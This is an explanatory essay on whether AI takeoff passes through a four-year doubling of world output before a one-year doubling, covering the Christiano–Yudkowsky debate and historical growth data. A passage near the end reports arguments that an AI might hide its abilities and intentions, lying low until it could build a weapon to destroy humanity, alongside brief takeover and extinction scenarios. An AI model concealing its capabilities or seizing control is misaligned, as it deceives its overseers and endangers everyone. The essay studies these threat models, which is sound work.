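# Does AI takeoff pass through intermediate doublings of world output?

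## The question and the terms it uses

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. People have long disagreed about how abrupt this period would be, and they have often misunderstood each other because they measured abruptness in different ways. In 2018 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what their makers intend), proposed measuring it by world output, or gross world product (GWP), which is the value of all goods and services produced in a year, adjusted for inflation. World output currently takes a little over twenty years to double. Christiano asked whether, if AI one day makes it double in a single year, it will already have doubled over some four-year period. He calls a takeoff slow if this happens, and he expects it to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the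 Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects growth to stay near its usual rate until a superintelligence appears.

The answer matters because the speed of takeoff affects both how much warning there is and what the world looks like when very powerful AI arrives. Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) that a faster takeoff leaves less time to respond to early signs of danger and fewer people paying attention to them. In a slower takeoff, weaker systems have more time to change the world first, for instance by shifting the balance between attack and defence in computer security.

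### Growth rates and doubling times

An economy that grows by a fraction g every year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. At 3% growth, that is 0.693 divided by 0.0296, or about 23 years. The International Monetary Fund puts world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecasts 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). If any of those rates held, output would double in 20 to 23 years.

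Running the formula backwards gives the growth needed for a doubling in T years, which is 2^(1/T) − 1.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Output after four years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.13 |
| 9.1% | 8 years | 1.41 |
| 18.9% | 4 years | 2 |
| 41.4% | 2 years | 4 |
| 100% | 1 year | 16 |

To double in four years, world output would have to sustain about six times today's growth rate. Davidson notes that the five-year average of world growth last exceeded 5% in 1974. An intermediate doubling is one like this, much faster than today's doublings but much slower than the explosive ones that might follow.

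### What "before" has to mean

Christiano predicts that there will be "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles", and that it will come "before the first 1 year interval in which world output doubles". He adds a similar prediction in brackets, "an 8 year doubling before a 2 year doubling", and so on.

The word "before" is slightly ambiguous. It could mean that the four-year interval ends before the one-year interval ends, or that it ends before the one-year interval begins. A takeoff can fail the test only under the second, stricter reading.

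Suppose growth changes as abruptly as possible, with output doubling every 23 years until some 1 January and every year from then on. The first one-year doubling runs from 1 January to 31 December. The four-year window that ends on about 11 November of the same year includes 3.14 years at the old rate, which add 3.14/23, or 0.14, of a doubling. The remaining 0.86 of a year is at the new rate and adds 0.86 of a doubling. Output therefore doubles over that four-year window, which ends seven weeks before the first one-year doubling does. So on the loose reading, even a jump straight from 23-year to one-year doublings counts as a slow takeoff.

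This does not depend on the figure of 23 years, because any growing economy would pass. A four-year window that ends when the one-year doubling ends contains that doubling and the three years before it. If the economy grew at all in those three years, output more than doubles over the window, so the window could end slightly earlier and still contain a doubling.

The four-year doubling therefore has to be complete by the time the first one-year doubling starts. In the example, output grows by a factor of 2^(4/23), or about 13%, in the four years up to 1 January. The test requires 100%, so the path fails, as it should. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses this reading in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), where it looks for an earlier doubling completed "before the beginning of the n year doubling". Daniel Kokotajlo, that page's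 corresponding author, states the test the same way in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020).

Read strictly, the test is about accumulated growth, so an economy can pass through the intermediate growth rates and still fail it. If growth runs at 3%, then at 30% for two years, then at 100%, output rises by a factor of 1.03² × 1.3² = 1.79 over the four years before the jump to 100%. That growth would be unprecedented in the modern world economy, but it falls short of a doubling. A third year at 30% would raise the factor to 1.03 × 1.3³ = 2.26, which meets the test.

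The companion sentence about eight-year and two-year doublings can detect an abrupt jump in growth that the main sentence doesn't. For example, output might double every 23 years, then abruptly double in two years, and then double every year. The four years before the first one-year doubling include the whole two-year doubling, so this path passes the main test, even though growth jumps from an ordinary rate straight to 41% a year. It fails the companion test because output rises by only 27% in the eight years before the two-year doubling.

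### The same test as a ratio

Davidson restates the idea using the ratio of each doubling time to the next, which covers every step. In his example, an economy's doublings take 24 years (roughly today's rate), then 8, 2 and 1, so the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls a ratio of 4 or more fast takeoff and a ratio of 2 or less slow takeoff. Christiano's own best guess in 2017 was a ratio of 2. The jump from 23 years to one year has a ratio of 23. The path with a lone two-year doubling in the middle has ratios of 11.5 and 2, so the break came at the first step.

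The restatement does not match Christiano's test exactly. In Davidson's example, the eight-year doubling is complete when the two-year doubling begins, and output more than doubles in the four years before the one-year doubling, so the path satisfies both sentences of Christiano's test. But its middle ratio of 4 counts as fast under Davidson's labels, and its first ratio of 3 has no label. The difference hardly matters for a jump of 20 or a steady run of 2s, but it can decide whether a path counts as slow or fast when the ratios are around 3 to 5. It is best to use "slow takeoff" for paths that pass Christiano's test and "fast takeoff" for paths that fail it, and to give the ratio alongside as a number.

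Davidson also uses a simpler measure, the time it takes world growth to rise from 5% a year to 20%. Over that period, the doubling time falls from 14 years to just under 4. He finds this measure easier to grasp than the ratio but concedes that its endpoints are fairly arbitrary.

### Continuous, quick, and visible in output

"Slow takeoff" invites at least three readings, and a good deal of the confusion in the debate comes from sliding between them.

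One concerns discontinuous progress, in which some advance lifts a measure of AI capability far above its earlier trend, or the rate of improvement itself suddenly increases. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years the same gain would have taken at the old pace. Simple arithmetic shows that continuous progress is not equivalent to passing the test.

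Whether intermediate doublings appear depends not only on whether growth is continuous but also on how long the acceleration lasts compared with the four years that the test requires. Suppose the growth rate of world output, counted in doublings per year, climbs in a straight line from 1/23 to 1 and stays there, so that neither output nor its growth rate jumps. If the climb takes three years, output triples in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, and the path passes the test. If the climb takes one year, output rises by only 57% in those four years, and the path fails. The dividing line is a climb of about 21 months. A path with discontinuities can also pass, as when an economy switches overnight from 23-year to four-year doublings, keeps those up for a decade and then switches overnight to one-year doublings.

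Scott Alexander, who had himself used the phrase "slow takeoff", compares takeoff to Mount Everest in *Davidson on takeoff speeds* to show that a continuous takeoff can still be fast. The mountain's face is continuous, with each point barely higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but it is still too steep to ski safely.

The terms "slow" and "fast" takeoff also have an older meaning, based on calendar time, which can cause confusion. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration: decades or centuries for a slow one, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. As the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* explains, he measures from the point when a machine reaches human-level intelligence to the arrival of superintelligence. Christiano's test doesn't use those endpoints. If an economy doubled in four years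 and then again in one, and the same five years separated human-level AI from superintelligence, the takeoff would be slow for Christiano and moderate for Bostrom. A takeoff could even be slow for Christiano and fast for Bostrom, if AI below human level produced the four-year doubling and the step from human level to superintelligence then took a week.

Christiano's "slow" takeoff is still fast by ordinary standards. Kokotajlo recalls him describing it as like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. If the Industrial Revolution took 150 years, a slow takeoff would take between 18 months and 15 years.

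Many readers took "slow takeoff" to mean that powerful AI was a long way off. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* says that its author long read the term this way too, but now thinks a slow takeoff might well reach superintelligence sooner on average. The post proposes "smooth" and "sharp" in place of "slow" and "fast". In a smooth takeoff, AI systems help to build better AI systems all along, whereas in a sharp one nobody applies them seriously to AI research until near the end. A commenter objected that the new words do not capture duration either. Suppose that the first AI able to transform the economy needs 3 × 10³³ arithmetic operations to train, that a superintelligence needs 10³⁴, and that adding computing power is enough to get from one to the other. The second figure is only about three times the first, so the two systems might arrive a year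 apart, with no jump in between. The takeoff would be smooth and short, and it could still be decades away.

Davidson distinguishes between a takeoff in what AI systems can do and a takeoff in their effect on the economy. He measures capability takeoff mainly by the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, weighting tasks by what people earned doing them in 2020. "Readily" means that the necessary changes to software and working practices would pay for themselves and would take less than a year if firms made them a priority. He measures economic takeoff by the time between AI adding about $5 trillion a year to world output and AI causing a transformation on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, with growth perhaps ten times its previous rate.

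Capability takeoff can be faster or slower than economic takeoff. If capability rises quickly while regulation and safety concerns keep advanced AI out of most workplaces, and those barriers then give way over decades, the economic takeoff is slow. If adoption delays shrink as systems improve, a slow capability takeoff can produce a fast economic one, because later, stronger systems enter the economy almost at once while earlier, weaker ones are still waiting for approval. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* adds that gradually improving AI may have no large effect on total output until it is close to transforming everything, so GDP may change quickly even when the technology improves slowly.

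Christiano's test measures only AI's economic effect. A failed test could mean that AI capability jumped suddenly, that it rose steadily but too quickly for a four-year doubling to occur, or that useful systems existed for years with little effect on measured output. Kokotajlo concludes that output is a poor indicator to watch.

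## Why Christiano expects intermediate doublings and Yudkowsky does not

Christiano's case for a four-year doubling is mostly a claim about how people develop technology. He set it out in an essay in February 2018, and it comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

- For most things that people want to build, a slightly worse version is easier to build. If many people are trying, and the worse version is almost as good, somebody will build it first.
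- An AI slightly worse than an incredibly powerful one would change the world almost as much, and would make the economy grow almost as fast.
- World output will therefore speed up before the most powerful AI systems exist.

Christiano infers that powerful AI will arrive in a world that weaker AI is already changing very quickly. He describes a fast takeoff as one in which growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period at 30%. He also infers that AI affects the world more and sooner in a slower takeoff, because weaker systems are already doing a great deal before the strongest arrive.

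Neither premise establishes how long the worse version comes before the better one, and Christiano's test depends on that. In one of his examples, the gap is six months. He argues that if someone can raise a sum of money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been profitable for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that merely transformed the world.

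Six months is far too short for a four-year doubling. Even the steady climb in growth worked out earlier needs about 21 months, or three and a half six-month steps. If the training cost halves with each step back, the AI at the start of the climb costs about an eleventh as much to train as the one at the end. Christiano's argument therefore depends on a series of worse versions across that range of costs, with the early ones useful enough to raise world economic growth.

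Steady technical progress doesn't guarantee intermediate doublings. Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) describes an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Somebody publishes a paper in a third-tier journal the year it goes from 5 to 15, and everything in society changes the year it goes from 66 to 200. The rate of progress is the same throughout, but almost all of the effect comes at the end.

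### Where a jump might come from

Christiano considers the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument against his view. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, yet chimpanzees have no science and hardly any technology. If AI developed the same way, the slightly worse version would be like a chimpanzee and add almost nothing to output. Humans and chimpanzees have been separate for about 7 million of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. Alexander applies the same fraction to the history of AI since 1955 and finds that the equivalent jump might take about one year. He calls the comparison very forced, but a path like that would fail Christiano's test.

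Christiano replies that evolution selected for leaving more offspring, not for producing technology, and a chimpanzee with a slight gift for science would not have left more. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at science could therefore go unused for millions of years. AI developers want their systems to be useful, so they will make such changes as soon as they find them. Alexander compares evolution to a company that improves its products for years without a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales go from nearly nothing to millions overnight, but only because management had overlooked something obvious.

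Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage in September 2021 and then argued with Christiano directly. He accepted that progress should look at least somewhat different when people are aiming for general ability, but still thought the human case was evidence of what is possible. Natural selection shaped human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet the same brains can also build nuclear power plants. Since relatively few genetic changes separate humans from chimpanzees, a small change in design can evidently bring a huge range of new abilities. AI developers might come across such a change before weaker systems have had time to double world output.

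A thought experiment in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* separates the two explanations. Suppose that someone bred monkeys for their progress towards a technological civilisation until they built one. On Christiano's account, their progress should be much more continuous than that of human ancestors. The post slightly favours the view that it would be about as abrupt. A commenter defended Christiano by arguing that continuity depends on what is selected for, not on the skill of whoever is selecting, so even developers as clumsy as evolution would produce a continuous takeoff if they judged each system by its usefulness.

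Another reader pointed out to Christiano that people of average intelligence have brains about the same size as the mathematician John von Neumann's but are much worse at making technology. Christiano thought his earlier reply still applied, but a little less strongly, because evolution came closer to selecting humans for technical ability than to selecting chimpanzees for it.

Christiano's reply gives a good reason why the jump in human evolution might not happen again. His evidence that usefulness will rise gradually comes from the history of other technologies, not from this reply. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises the reply at length but reports only a slight shift in view towards a very fast takeoff.

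### Missing insights, thresholds and self-improvement

One argument against intermediate doublings is that general intelligence may depend on a key insight that nobody has had yet, and that AI would go from being of limited use to being overwhelming once someone had it. Christiano answered that technologies have rarely developed like this, and that AI applications have so far depended relatively little on single insights. He asked for counterexamples, and Yudkowsky's included the Wright brothers' aeroplane, nuclear weapons and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players.

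Christiano and Yudkowsky also discussed AlphaGo. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been improving by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, a gain that would have taken 16 years at that rate but took about five. Allowing for faster hardware, Christiano first judged DeepMind to be five or six years ahead of schedule. He then raised his estimate to about ten.

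Christiano thought a large, well-funded team could easily overtake the individual programmers working on Go because there were so few of them. He expects AI to become an industry that has already spent trillions of dollars on research, where a team would find it much harder to do the same. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending on AI research went from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

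Yudkowsky replied that a huge industry can still neglect the approach that turns out to matter. Somebody might spend $1 billion on it before anybody else had spent $100 million, just as the Wright brothers worked on one neglected corner of transport. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who took part in the discussions, explained that in Christiano's view the Wright brothers' first flight had no immediate effect on the travel industry, and aircraft became important only after decades of investment. Christiano thinks the AI equivalent of that flight has already happened, with systems such as AlexNet, the image-recognition program that drew attention to neural networks in 2012, while Yudkowsky thinks it will be the first general intelligence. The aeroplane is a precedent for a sudden new ability, but not for a sudden rise in output. For AI to be different, the first general intelligence would have to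 be able to change the world before an industry grew up around it.

The argument has since come up again over AI that works differently from today's language models. *Foom and doom 1: brain in a box in a basement* argues that getting from the first impressive system of this kind to superintelligence would take very little research. A commenter objected that Christiano's points apply to any new approach, because the earliest versions would probably need enormous amounts of computing power. The commenter expected that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, someone with a much larger cluster of chips would have trained a system that automates big parts of AI research. But if the gap were only a little over a year, there still wouldn't be time for a four-year doubling of world output.

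A related worry is that AI might cross a universality threshold, beyond which a system can learn whatever it needs and go on improving indefinitely. Christiano expects AI to cross it early, while still weak, because if universality is very useful, developers will give up speed or accept higher costs to get it. Yudkowsky found this plausible but thought it did not settle the timing, since someone could run the new design with 100 times as much computing power. A slow takeoff would require the design to become useful enough within about a year to double world output over the next four years, yet take at least five years to become dangerous.

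Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, might also cause a jump. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. In 2021 he described AI research whose doubling times shrink from 12 months to 6 and then to 3. He expects AI to overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, and he thinks AI would then take about a year to double its impact.

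Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear pile, in which a tiny change can have an enormous effect. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 more, the reaction dies out, but if it leads to 1.001, the reaction grows until something stops it. How fast it grows also depends on how long each generation lasts. At 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles only about every 690 generations, and the growth is quick only because a generation lasts a small fraction of a second. An AI system might take months to produce its successor, and growth at the same rate per generation would then be much slower.

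Christiano's own figures may still be too fast for his forecast. If the doubling times keep halving, the whole acceleration takes only 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 months. For the four-year doubling to finish in time, output would have to be growing very quickly before AI research reached its 12-month doubling.

Christiano sees nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his historical pattern. He says he would be fairly persuaded that AI will jump if the arguments for it were anywhere near as strong as they were for nuclear weapons. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that the bomb relied on entirely new physics, which gave people a reason to expect a jump before anyone had tested one. He knew of nothing comparable in AI. Christiano also thinks the jump was smaller than it looks. The Manhattan Project took years and cost tens of billions of dollars, and greatly improving on conventional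 weapons in destruction per dollar would have taken a few more years and tens of billions more. Yudkowsky replied that, with a suitable choice of measure, someone could make even the atomic bomb look like business as usual. On either measure, the bomb is a precedent for a jump in military power rather than in world output.

### What Yudkowsky said in 2021

Yudkowsky objected to the claim that a slow takeoff means a larger impact, sooner. The claim is true if superintelligence arrives on the same date in both cases. If that date is 2040, AI will have done much more by 2038 in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. But he said that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the big effects to come later, counting from the present. For example, they might expect AI to start changing the economy in 2034 and reach superintelligence in 2045, while he expects little to happen until 2035 and everything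 to happen then. Both men could be right about "sooner" because they are holding different things fixed, and Christiano's test does not depend on calendar dates.

Yudkowsky also denied expecting growth of 3,000% a year. He expected growth to stay near 5% until an AI killed everybody within seconds. If the AI's later conversion of the solar system counted as a one-year doubling, he was happy to predict that no four-year doubling would come before it.

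Part of Yudkowsky's case was that regulation and slow adoption would keep weaker AI from having much effect on output. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and the rest of the time goes to getting it approved and distributed, so an AI that designed one in an hour would make little difference. An AI that could build houses cheaply would still face the laws that stop people from building them now. World output is also the sum of many things, most of which depend on several stages of production, so a big improvement at one stage may hardly change the total.

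Christiano replied that AI could increase the production of factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines, and that a few companies could account for much of the growth. He estimated that Google was about 1% of the American economy and imagined it and its peers reaching 10% to 20%. He thought some governments might refuse to let people build, but that it was unlikely all of them would.

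One region willing to allow rapid growth could be enough to double world output in four years, but it would have to grow very fast. If the region started with a fifth of world output and the rest of the world continued to grow at 3% a year, the region would have to grow by 53% a year, multiplying its output by 5.5 over the four years.

Christiano granted that barriers could produce a fast takeoff. If people would not or could not use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day began to, he thought a hard takeoff was very likely. This could happen even if the technology had improved smoothly all along.

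Yudkowsky also thought the decisive events would come before output could double. He expected the most dangerous system to be a prototype, much more advanced than anything on sale. The company that built it might be able to make a true self-driving car with the same technology, but he expected the world to end a few years before regulators would have approved the car. In a mock dialogue, he had a defender of slow takeoff imagine an AI that appears five years before the dangerous one, spreads through the economy in one year and doubles output in the next four. He asked what kind of AI this could be, and why nobody would build something more general in those five years.

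Weaker systems might also hide what they can do. He argued that an AI that could conceal 95% of its intentions would have reason to wait, while one sure of concealing all of them could act. In Alexander's example, an AI with an IQ of 200 doubles its IQ every six months and needs to reach 800 to build a weapon that would destroy humanity. Its best strategy is to lie low for a year. Until it acted, growth would be lower than its real abilities could support.

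Alexander treats regulation and deception as separate from the dispute over whether AI progress is continuous. This distinction is useful because Christiano could be right that AI progress is continuous while Yudkowsky is right that world output won't pass through intermediate doublings.

Christiano responded to the decisive prototype by applying his original argument to it. If a system could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, then a system that existed years earlier could have done the same in a month, and would have taken off first. A month is still much too short for a four-year doubling, so he has to repeat the argument until he reaches a system whose self-improvement takes years. Yudkowsky thinks the argument fails before it reaches such a system, because self-improvement doesn't sustain itself below some level of ability.

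Yudkowsky imagined one way that world output might double in four years. A group could use a language model to persuade voters and politicians in several rich countries to open their borders and allow more housing. He thought everyone would still die afterwards, and he found it strange to care so much about GDP.

### Is a slow takeoff a conjunction?

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarized these objections. He argued, presenting Yudkowsky's view as he understood it, that Christiano's prediction was far less than 30% likely because it required so many conditions to hold. Yudkowsky confirmed the summary. The table below lists these conditions and shows what would happen if each one failed. "Neither" means that no one-year doubling ever happens, so a four-year doubling cannot come before one.

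| Condition | If it fails |
|---|---|
| World output doubles in some one-year period | Neither |
| It doubles over a four-year period before that | Fast takeoff, by definition |
| AI capable of producing this growth is achievable before the world ends | Fast if superintelligence then doubles output in a year; otherwise neither |
| That AI does not speed up research enough to bring superintelligence in under four years | Fast if the superintelligence's production counts as output; neither if it does not |
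| Superintelligence does not arrive within the four years anyway | Fast if the superintelligence's production counts as output; neither if it does not |
| Researchers decide to develop the weaker AI before superintelligence | Fast if they build superintelligence directly; neither if they build nothing of the kind |
| People use the weaker AI to pursue many kinds of large economic gain | Fast if they all start late and at once, or if superintelligence comes first; neither if they never start |
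| Regulation is favourable | Fast if the barriers collapse suddenly or superintelligence gets around them; neither if they hold |
| The groups with the weaker AI want to transform the economy (a condition Bensinger adds tentatively) | Fast if they go straight on to superintelligence; neither if they stop |

Multiplying the probabilities of all the conditions in the table would count the same doubts twice, because the conditions are not independent and some are not separate. The top two rows restate Christiano's prediction, and the others are reasons why a four-year doubling might or might not happen. A long list of conditions can also make almost anything look unlikely. Six independent conditions with an 80% chance each would all hold only 26% of the time.

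Several of the other conditions tend to hold or fail together. If superintelligence is very hard to build, it probably won't arrive within four years, with or without help from weaker AI. Researchers' and businesses' decisions both depend on how profitable the weaker AI looks. Also, not every researcher has to make the right decision. If ten laboratories each had an independent 20% chance of developing the technology, there would be an 89% chance that at least one did. Yudkowsky would object that laboratories often overlook the same things, which would make the chance lower.

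Other conditions make each other less likely. Christiano needs AI that is powerful enough to transform the economy but does not lead to anything much more powerful for several years. The more capable an AI is of doubling world output, however, the more likely it is to be capable of speeding up AI research, and so of bringing superintelligence in less than four years. If each condition had an 80% chance, the chance of both could then be lower than the 64% it would be if they were independent. This is the most serious difficulty for Christiano in Bensinger's list. Regulation is the condition least tied to the technology, although governments might well change their rules once they saw how much growth was possible.

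Yudkowsky's expectation also depends on certain conditions. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the 2021 discussions, said that feedback from AI to better hardware and software is enough to produce accelerating growth. In his view, a sudden algorithmic leap with no weaker predecessors would be "a separate, additional miracle" happening at the same time. This counts against such a leap, but not against a fast takeoff in which progress is smooth but too quick for intermediate doublings, or in which regulation keeps AI out of the economy until the end.

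Bensinger's argument also could make a slow takeoff unlikely without making a fast one likely, because several of the failures in the table may leave no one-year doubling at all. If AI killed everyone and nobody counted what it produced afterwards, measured output would fall to zero without ever having doubled in a year. If AI made world output double every four years for decades but never faster, Bensinger would have to count Christiano's prediction as false, even though AI had transformed the economy gradually, much as Christiano expected.

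## What ten thousand years of world output show

Christiano's post *Hyperbolic growth* (2017), written a few months before he proposed his test, lists how long each past doubling of world output took, using estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong. Output doubled over the thousand years to AD 1000, and later doublings took about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20 years, ending in 1995. Christiano's test can be applied at any scale by checking whether output had already doubled in 4n years before it first doubled in n years. The sharpest step in his list is from 600 years to 200, a ratio of 3, which is less than the test's limit of 4, so world output passes at every step.

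Christiano thought the "smart money" was on this acceleration eventually resuming, with world output doubling in 20 years, then 10, 5, 2, 1 and half a year. He had little idea whether the sequence would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075. Doubling in the ten years from 2025 would require growth of about 7% a year, roughly twice the actual rate, so the version starting in 2025 has not begun.

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* has a longer series of doubling times and their ratios, calculated from data that David Roodman assembled at Open Philanthropy.

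| Period | Doubling time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5000–3000 BC | 1,293 years | |
| 3000–2000 BC | 1,014 years | 1.3 |
| 2000–1000 BC | 1,081 years | 0.9 |
| 1000–500 BC | 480 years | 2.3 |
| 500–200 BC | 493 years | 1.0 |
| 200 BC–AD 1100 | 1,055 years | 0.5 |
| 1100–1500 | 539 years | 2.0 |
| 1500–1820 | 223 years | 2.4 |
| 1820–1870 | 83 years | 2.7 |
| 1870–1913 | 33 years | 2.5 |
| 1913–1940 | 31 years | 1.1 |
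| 1940–1962 | 26 years | 1.2 |
| 1962–1977 | 15 years | 1.7 |
| 1977–2000 | 23 years | 0.7 |
| 2000–2019 | 19 years | 1.2 |

The ratios are between 2 and 3 from 1100 to 1913, and below 2 ever since. They don't settle the result on their own, because most of the rows give the pace of growth between two dates rather than a complete doubling. Between 1820 and 1870, for example, output rose by only about half. If growth was steady within each period, output first doubled in 33 years starting in 1870. Over the previous 132 years it had risen by a factor of 1.96, just short of the doubling the test requires. A small correction to the estimates would reverse that result, so it would be wrong to call it a failure. But the industrial acceleration was closer to the limit than ratios of 2 to 3 suggest.

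AI Impacts ran the scaled test on a series that comes mostly from DeLong and found no failure in the industrial period but two apparent failures much earlier. Output doubled in the 1,000 years from 4000 to 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled in the 6,000 years from 10,000 to 4000 BC, and the records show no earlier doubling within 24,000 years. At the pace recorded over the previous 15,000 years, a doubling would have taken around 45,000 years. People began farming in about 9000 BC, near the start of this acceleration.

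The medieval data also come close to failing the test. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. The data pass only because output had doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200. Output shrank between 1100 and 1300, so some of the later growth may have been recovery.

### How good the early figures are

No one measured world output for most of history, so researchers estimate it by multiplying a guess at the population by an income close to subsistence. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled many of the population estimates, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." In a plain-language account for Open Philanthropy, Roodman explains that his figure for 10,000 BC is 4 million people times $400 a year, or $1.6 billion. His next figure is for 5000 BC.

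Gaps this wide could change the result of the test. Suppose that nearly all the growth between 10,000 and 4000 BC came after 8000 BC. Output would then have doubled in the 4,000 years before 4000 BC, and the doubling from 4000 to 3000 BC would pass the test. But the earlier failure would get worse, because a 4,000-year doubling would follow a pace of one doubling in 45,000 years. If the doubling time falls from 45,000 years to 1,000 in two steps, at least one step must shorten it by a factor of 6.7 or more. Rearranging growth within the gap therefore can't remove both failures. Much faster growth before 10,000 BC could remove both, and the estimates for that period are the weakest.

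### A smooth curve through the record

The simplest way to describe accelerating growth is to let the growth rate depend on how large output already is:

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Here Y is world output, t is time, and a and b are constants. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, aY^b. If b is 0, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If b is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output does.

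Roodman uses a small example to show why growth might accelerate like this. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The economy now has four times as much to reinvest, so over the next generation each input grows by 4 units instead of 1, from 2 to 6. Tripling the inputs raises output ninefold, from 4 to 36, compared with a fourfold rise in the first generation.

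In the equation's exact solution, output that starts at Y reaches infinity after R = 1/(abY^b) years. Doubling Y divides R by 2^b, so each doubling takes a fraction 1 − 2^(−b) of the time remaining when it begins, and 1/2^b as long as the doubling before it.

Christiano's test now depends only on b. The doubling just before the first one-year doubling takes 2^b years. The curve passes the test exactly when that doubling fits into four years, which means b is at most 2. The ratio between successive doubling times is the same all along the curve, so the threshold for an eight-year doubling before a two-year one is also 2.

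The table below assumes that the next doubling of world output takes 23 years and that output then follows the curve.

| b | Ratio | Output when the first one-year doubling begins (now = 1) | Growth factor over the four years before that | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.46 | 300 | 4.4 | Passes |
| 1 | 2 | 23 | 3 | Passes |
| 1.22 | 2.33 | 13 | 2.6 | Passes |
| 2 | 4 | 4.8 | 2 | Just passes |
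| 3 | 8 | 2.8 | 1.65 | Fails |

With b = 1, successive doublings take 23, 11.5, 5.8, 2.9, 1.4 and 0.7 years, and so on, for a total of 46 years. The first one-year doubling begins after 44 years, and output triples in the four years before it.

The exponent of 0.55 comes from Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, which estimated it from world output since 10,000 BC, with a standard error of 0.05. With this exponent, each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the last: 23 years, then 15.7, 10.7, 7.3, 5.0, 3.4, 2.3, 1.6 and 1.1. The exponent of 1.22 comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who in 1993 fitted a similar equation to a million years of population estimates. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* gives a range equivalent to b between 0.5 and 0.75. All of these are far below 2, so if the next acceleration follows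 any of these curves, it will easily pass Christiano's test.

The standard error of 0.05 for b makes the result look more secure than it is, because it assumes that one smooth curve, plus random shocks, produced the whole record. Such a curve averages over any jumps. Output growth probably jumped when farming began, yet the fitted exponent is still only 0.55.

Roodman built the shocks into his model, so he could check whether history looks like a typical run of it. He borrowed the method from finance, where similar equations describe share prices. Most of the observed figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. But when he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its predictions. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even when he included the growth of the preceding decades in the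 fit. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

The curve also reaches infinity, which no economy can do. Roodman's median date for this is 2047, give or take 16 years. He takes this to mean that output could become enormous, or that some limit missing from the model would take effect. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse. For Christiano's test, the curve has to hold only until the first one-year doubling, but that is still far beyond the data. Starting from a 23-year doubling and using Roodman's exponent, the world economy would be about 300 times its present size by then. If AI made output double in a year while the economy was still near its present size, growth would already have left the historical curve.

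### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks that growth was mostly steady and that it sped up in a few rare transitions. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, models two million years of world product with three growth modes, each with its own constant doubling time. His formula for combining an old mode X with a new one Z is

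Y = (X^p + Z^p)^(1/p)

The power p determines how sharp the transition is. If p is 1, the formula adds the two growth modes together. A very large p makes growth switch to the faster mode almost at once, and a p close to 0 makes the transition very slow.

| Mode | Doubling time | Year it overtakes the old mode | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 |
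| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 0.094 |

The farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 140 times as fast as the farming economy. The transition to farming was sharp, while the transition to industry was very gradual. Hanson attributes the difference to whether the new mode substituted for the old one or complemented it. Farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, but better farming freed workers for industry, and industry supplied better tools for farming.

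Hanson estimates the next growth mode by assuming it will speed up growth about as much as earlier ones did. Dividing the 6.3-year doubling time by each past speed-up (he includes the change from the growth of animal brains to the growth of hunting populations) gives a new doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. In a later version, Hanson (2000) says the evidence "weakly suggests" a mode this fast within the next century.

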